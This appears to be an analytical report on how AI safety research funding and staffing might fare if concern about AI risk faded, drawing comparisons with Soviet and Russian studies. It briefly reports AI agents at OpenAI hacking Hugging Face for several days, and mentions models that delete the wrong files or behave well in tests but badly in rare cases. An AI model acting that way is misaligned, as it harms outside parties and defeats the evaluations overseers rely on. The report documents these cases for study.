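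A growing danger can even make donors less willing to fund a field. Adam Webb, co-director of a graduate centre that Johns Hopkins runs with Nanjing University, told the student newspaper that work on China was harder to fund than it had been a decade earlier. American hostility to China had grown, and donors had become wary of what their grants might appear to support. He also thought that fewer people expected China to keep rising at its old pace. Webb's centre depends on cooperation with China, so it is more exposed to this wariness than a centre for military analysis would be.

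Engerman proposes that scholars study the whole world, "not just today's enemies". That would give a field a reason to exist in years without a pressing threat, but someone still has to find the reason persuasive. The historian Sergey Radchenko, who works on both Russia and China, told the same newspaper that universities were leaving posts empty across the humanities as professors retired. A Russian department that defended itself with Tolstoy instead of security would be appealing to universities that are also cutting literature. A second rationale helps most when a different patron acts on it, as when Bern's university library took over Peter Sager's collection after his anti-communist institute closed.

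### Fields that outlived their danger

One main case and two comparisons can more easily disprove a rule than establish one. MacArthur's exit shows that a field can lose its largest patron while its danger is growing, and Russian studies after 2022 shows that renewed danger does not always revive a field. Neither shows how common either outcome is. The three cases are also not independent, since all are American and the Carnegie Corporation helped fund all three. The evidence on political Islam is much thinner than the rest.

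The choice of cases also makes the outlook seem worse than it may be. Historians and journalists write about fields that collapse, because a collapse needs explaining. A field that lost its original danger and carried on teaching doesn't get that attention, and after fifty years its members may not know that it was originally funded because of a danger.

Several programmes funded under the law that Congress passed after Sputnik outlasted the Soviet Union. One was a federal student loan programme. The law also funded centres for Latin America, which by 2006 were receiving more Title VI money than those for Russia and its neighbours. The Soviet danger had helped to build Latin American studies too, but scholars in that field did not study the Soviet Union, so they still had their subject after it collapsed.

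## How AI safety would fare if concern about AI risk subsided

Americans are worried about AI in late 2026, so a loss of concern is hypothetical for now. In September the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and some 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Fortune reported another poll in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with differently worded questions and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them.

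In May 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen declared the AI safety movement dead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *AI #65* that the timing of the claim could hardly have been worse. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025.

The field's budget probably depends less on public concern than on a few donors' concern. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave about $82 million to technical AI safety in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a public issue. Public concern has grown since, but all the big funders of 2026 except the OpenAI Foundation had already been in the field for years. Since growing public concern seems to have brought in few new donors, a decline might not drive many away.

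### Four ways concern could subside

Researchers might find dependable ways to make advanced AI do what its developers intend, and to check that it does. The world would then need fewer people looking for such methods, and some decline would be sensible, as it was in parts of Soviet studies. Companies would still release new models, though, and somebody would have to apply the methods to each one. Donors might also believe too early that researchers had found these methods.

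AI progress could stall. If the models of 2030 were no better than those of 2026, people who fear AI systems that humans can't control would worry less. But existing models could still help criminals, and progress could resume.

AI might also keep improving without causing the harms that people forecast. Coefficient Giving explains its urgency partly by the chance that AI will transform the world within the next few years. If those years pass without a disaster, some donors will conclude that the risk was exaggerated. They might be right, but a few years without a disaster would be weak evidence, because experts who expected the Soviet Union to survive its problems were also right every year until it collapsed.

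Finally, politicians and donors could lose interest while the danger stayed the same. Governments have already begun to change how they describe the subject. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Later that year the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after President Trump had repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. The British institute kept studying whether models behave as intended, and in July 2025 it joined OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in backing a paper on how to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The new name may even have protected such work by giving it a justification that new ministers could accept.

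American politicians could divide further over AI, and government funding for AI safety could then depend on which party held power. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

Donors also have other causes ready. Reid (November 2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and its main donors would give $4.5 billion over three years to global health charities. When the Ford Foundation lost interest in Soviet studies, it moved to urban studies. If these donors lost interest in AI, they would already have the staff and plans to spend the money on malaria.

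### Who pays for AI safety, and why

Most of the philanthropic money comes from people who fear a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, aims to prevent the misuse of AI and conflict between AI systems, and also works on AI welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and gave about $29 million of its $34 million to AI work in 2025.

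The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its AI programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. Several of these causes would survive if fear of catastrophe faded.

| Funder | For AI safety in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
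| Longview Philanthropy | $177 million by June, perhaps $350 million over the year | Donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | Its own funds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million to $40 million | Mostly Tallinn |
| Lightcone Commons, a new grant fund | About $20 million in its first round | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| OpenAI Foundation | An unknown part of a planned $1 billion for all causes | Its stake in OpenAI |

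Without the OpenAI Foundation, these sums come to about $1.5 billion, but the total probably counts some money twice. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient Giving expects to move around $1 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, in 2026, and also advises dozens of other funders. A donor who takes advice from both Coefficient and Longview could appear in both totals, and Lightcone Commons spends money from people already in the table. If all of Longview's and Lightcone's money had been counted twice, about $1.1 billion would remain, so Coefficient supplies between two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths of the total. Even if the OpenAI Foundation put a quarter of its $1 billion into AI safety, Coefficient would still supply more than half. The MacArthur Foundation supplied a smaller share of nuclear security funding when it left that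 field.

Many of these commitments cover several years. Coefficient Giving's grant of $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years, and its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, covers two. So organisations will spend well under $1.5 billion in 2026.

AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for safety research, because customers will not trust a model that leaks their data or obeys an attacker. Many company staff also fear a catastrophe, so the spending reflects both motives. The companies spend much more on their own teams than on outside researchers, but they do not publish a comparable figure for the internal spending. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund that gave out about $9 million in 2024 and 2025. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to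 $50,000 each in credits for the company's own service.

Governments fund AI safety mainly to protect the state and its citizens against attack, though they also fund basic alignment research. Programmes in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union total roughly $340 million over several years. Coefficient Giving committed slightly more than that in August 2026 alone. Around 2023, when several governments opened safety institutes, it looked as if states might replace philanthropists as the main funders, but Coefficient's growth has since reversed that trend.

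### Where the researchers work

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists organisations and estimates how many full-time staff each has working on AI safety. A later version puts the field at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff in 2025. Sorting the original list by employer, without the closed organisations and one duplicate entry, gives this rough split:

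| Employer | Technical staff | Non-technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI developers | 90 | 20 |
| Other companies | 73 | 0 |
| Universities | 131 | 53 |
| Governments | 51 | 85 |
| Nonprofits and other bodies | 269 | 331 |
| Total | 614 | 489 |

On these figures, nonprofits employ a little over half of the field and two-thirds of its policy and advocacy workers. The author guessed the figures from websites and published research. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university objected that many academics study AI safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

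The post also seems to undercount company staff. It lists 15 technical staff at OpenAI. Olson's March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), found about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including some 200 at OpenAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. The counts use different definitions and dates, but if Olson's figure replaces the post's lower ones, companies employ about half of all technical researchers and nonprofits about 30 per cent.

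Different counts of technical researchers lead to different forecasts. If most work at nonprofits, a few donors could end most of their jobs. If half work at companies, much depends on what work the companies would still want from them.

### The collapse of FTX

AI safety has lost a large funder before. The Future Fund, the charity linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants in February 2022. By August it had given AI safety perhaps $32 million, of which $18.7 million can be traced to specific recipients. After FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund could make no more grants, and some recipients had to return money.

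Redwood Research's experience shows how much a loss of funding could hurt one organisation. In 2022 it received $6.6 million from the Future Fund and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the Future Fund no longer existed and Open Philanthropy gave $5.3 million, so Redwood's income from the two fell by more than two-thirds. Redwood survived and received a much larger grant in 2026.

The field as a whole kept growing. The forum post's author estimated that it had about 400 staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, though some of the increase comes from a more complete list. In 2024, 24 new organisations started, more than in any earlier year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and governments soon opened their institutes. Open Philanthropy, which had been a bigger funder than FTX, was still funding the field.

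Nuclear weapons policy also lost promised grants when FTX went bankrupt, and it recovered more slowly than AI safety. Nuclear danger was rising too, but large donors were more interested in AI. FTX's collapse is therefore good evidence that AI safety can recover from losing one donor while others are worried about AI, but poor evidence about what would happen if those donors stopped worrying.

### The argument that the field would shrink fast

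People who expect a rapid decline point first to Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding. Soviet studies had support from several foundations, two federal departments, the armed forces and the universities, and it still suffered when some of them withdrew. AI safety's nonprofits depend mostly on one organisation and a few rich people who know one another.

At Coefficient Giving, only one person besides the investigator now has to agree to a typical grant. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety twelve days after its staff first discussed the idea with the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman. It could also decide quickly to stop funding a field. A change of leadership there could do AI safety as much harm as Title VIII suffered when it lost its defenders.

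Many of the field's staff are also new. The money committed in 2026 comes to nearly $2 million for each person who worked on AI safety at a nonprofit or university in 2025. Some of it will buy computing power, but much will pay new staff, who will have had their jobs for only a year or two. Fellowship programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier. Newcomers were the first to leave nuclear policy when its funding ran short.

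A funder that is spending quickly because AI may transform the world within a few years will also have to reconsider if those years pass and it hasn't. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its work is worth doing even if powerful AI takes longer, so it might keep funding the field, but it would have less reason to spend a billion dollars a year.

### The argument that companies would absorb it

The best precedent for absorption is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first to produce answers that the second rates highly. A central concern of AI safety was how to teach an AI system goals that nobody could easily write down as a formula, and Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2017 that such a method could do this.

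Companies then found that the technique made chatbots more useful. It became a standard way to finish training a commercial model, and most people who use it today do not think of themselves as safety researchers. A search for papers on the technique and its close relatives finds 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. This work would have continued even if donors had abandoned AI safety in 2023.

On this view, much of the work in AI safety would continue even if concern about AI risk subsided. Airlines employ safety engineers even when passengers are not afraid of flying. A company that lets AI agents handle its payments would still want to know that they follow instructions and that outsiders cannot take control of them. Investors have already put about $268 million into five start-ups that protect AI models from attack or study how they work, and they expect a profit. Governments would still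 want to know whether a new model can break into computer networks.

AI agents at OpenAI recently spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped with an independent investigation. OpenAI and its customers had an obvious interest in learning what had gone wrong, which shows the demand for this work. But Redwood relies on philanthropy, which weakens the argument. A company could hire its own investigators, but outsiders would have less reason to trust their findings.

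Companies have also dropped long-term safety work while concern was high. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders left. Some of the research continued elsewhere, but OpenAI evidently did not need the team to sell its products. Olson counted only about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' employees as safety staff, even though most Americans were already worried at the time.

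### The argument that Soviet studies is the wrong comparison

Others reject the comparison with Soviet studies because the Soviet Union ceased to exist, whereas AI companies have reason to keep running and improving their systems regardless of how worried the public is. Scholars of Soviet politics had to find a new subject in 1992, but AI safety researchers would still have systems to study in 2032, and more capable ones than today's.

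Advances in AI would also keep giving people reasons to worry. After every large failure, the public and the companies would remember why they had wanted safety research, so concern might fall for a year or two and then return. Russian studies recovered only weakly when Russia became dangerous again, because universities had few posts to offer and training a specialist takes nearly two decades. A capable programmer can start useful work on AI safety after months of training, so money could rebuild AI safety much faster.

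The argument is strongest if concern subsides because AI keeps improving without causing the expected harms. It is weaker if progress stalls, because the systems would remain but stop improving. It is also weaker if researchers solve the safety problems, because much of the danger would be gone even though the systems remained.

Powerful AI systems will give researchers something to study, but somebody must still want to pay for the results, so the third view depends partly on the second. Nuclear weapons also remained after the Cold War, and the MacArthur Foundation still stopped funding nuclear security work. Unlike nuclear security groups, though, AI safety has some paying customers.

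### Critics who think little would be lost

Some critics would not regret a decline in AI safety, because they think that rich patrons created the field and that their money makes it look important. In a broad attack posted on social media, Bass (2026) accuses a "network" around Anthropic of "selling the problem, and then selling the solution". He says that Good Ventures holds a large stake in Anthropic and funds both METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He concludes that METR cannot judge Anthropic's models independently.

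Academic critics make a related but more measured argument. They describe online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions that reinforce one another and draw in students who already share the same beliefs. Many who work on AI ethics would rather focus attention on current harms, such as discrimination by automated systems. If they are right, public money and talent would do more good elsewhere once the patrons left.

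Bass is right that a foundation with Anthropic shares has a financial interest in the company, and an evaluator that publishes damaging results could lower the value of those shares. This conflict of interest is real, but it does not show whether METR has softened any results. METR is also not part of "Anthropic's payroll", as he claims, because a grant from a shareholder is not a salary from the company.

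A field's funding source alone does not show that its work is worthless. Harvard's researchers learned a good deal about Soviet society from Air Force-funded interviews with refugees. Companies with no interest in raising alarm about AI adopted learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop. The critics have a stronger case against work that only donors worried about AI risk have wanted to use, although a warning about a real danger could also fit that description.

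### Work with a second use

It is disputed whether safety research would decline rapidly or be absorbed into other work. The answer depends partly on how much of the research would be useful to people who did not fear a catastrophe. Protection against attackers, tests of what a model can do, and tools that monitor AI agents at work clearly would be useful to them. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may be useful too, since investors have put $50 million into Goodfire, which sells it.

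AI safety research already looks more like something a company would pay for than it did in 2020, and this shift happened while concern about AI risk was rising. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts safety papers by subject and finds that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling grew from 18 per cent of papers in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 56 per cent to 33 per cent. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, fell from 18 per cent to under 1 per cent. The early shares may rest on few papers, and a smaller share of a fast-growing field need not mean fewer papers.

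Agent foundations research has no obvious commercial buyer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did the most to create the field, gave up technical research in 2024 to focus on communication and policy. Campaigns to slow AI development have no commercial buyer either, because companies would be paying people to restrain them. Both would need funding from donors worried about AI risk or from a government that wanted the work done.

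Companies would also choose which questions to research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that corporate research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release and gives less attention to problems, such as bias, that appear once people use them. Customers notice when a model deletes the wrong files, but a model that behaves well in tests and badly in rare situations may go unnoticed, and a company under pressure to cut costs has little reason to look for one.

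### Donors' wealth in AI shares

Nobody who funded Soviet studies got rich from the Soviet Union, so its collapse did not make the field's patrons poorer. Several of AI safety's patrons, however, own parts of AI companies. Bass, a hostile critic, says that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later and made up most of its portfolio. But Chen, who helps run a platform for AI safety grants, also suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI by design.

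Much of the money that the field hopes for comes from the same source. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described a further $40 billion a year in possible giving that depended on two companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. Only part of this will go to AI safety.

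A stall in AI progress could therefore reduce both fear of AI and funding for AI safety. Chen asked people in the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person, who would have guessed higher, reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had put it at 10 per cent. If Bass's figure is right, such a fall would cost Good Ventures more than $6 billion, about six years of AI grants at the 2026 rate. Its shares would then be worth less than half of what it and Coefficient Giving have promised to global health for 2027 and 2028, though Good Ventures has other assets.

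One of Chen's respondents suggested that this might not matter, because safety funding is worth much less if AI progress has stalled. That is reasonable if the stall lasts. But if progress resumes after five years, the field will have lost its staff just before it needs them again.

If AI kept improving and the harms did not appear, or if researchers solved the problems, donors' shares would probably rise, giving them more money but less reason to spend it on safety. Donors who were still a little worried might then give more than they do today, because even a small part of a much larger fortune could exceed what they give now. A rapid decline in funding is most likely after a crash, when even donors who were still worried would have less to give.

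Having several funders protects an organisation less than it seems to. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the nonprofit's five main funders as a way to "weather funding environment changes". They include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies finance. A fourth, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. If one funder changed its priorities, the others could help, but in a crash several would have less money at the same time.

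### Who controls the permanent posts

Russian studies lost expertise when university departments stopped hiring specialists, regardless of what the regional centres wanted. Universities employ only about a sixth of the people on the forum post's list, and many of these are students and temporary researchers in a group led by one professor. The professor may have tenure, but the rest of the group depends on grants.

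Computer science departments control the posts in technical AI safety, and they have less reason to reject safety researchers than political scientists had to reject Russia specialists. Someone who studies how models fail can usually also teach machine learning and publish in its main journals and conferences. If concern about AI risk subsided, these professors would probably keep their jobs, but they might change their research, as many social scientists trained as Russia specialists did. A count of posts would then show no decline, even if few of the professors still worked on safety.

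At companies, managers can move a safety researcher to another team within weeks. Most nonprofits have no comparable income of their own and must keep renewing their grants. If concern subsided, they would lose experienced staff, who are already scarce. New recruits may need only months of training, but they need those staff to provide it.

Donors could protect some of this capacity by endowing posts. At a return of 4 per cent, $1 billion would provide $40 million a year indefinitely, enough for 100 researchers at $400,000 each for salary and computing. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years because they need time to grow, which favours spending now. An endowment would also leave most of the money unspent when it was needed if powerful AI arrives soon. But if donors spend now and powerful AI arrives later than they expect, the field will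 have many recent recruits and little income that does not depend on donors staying worried.
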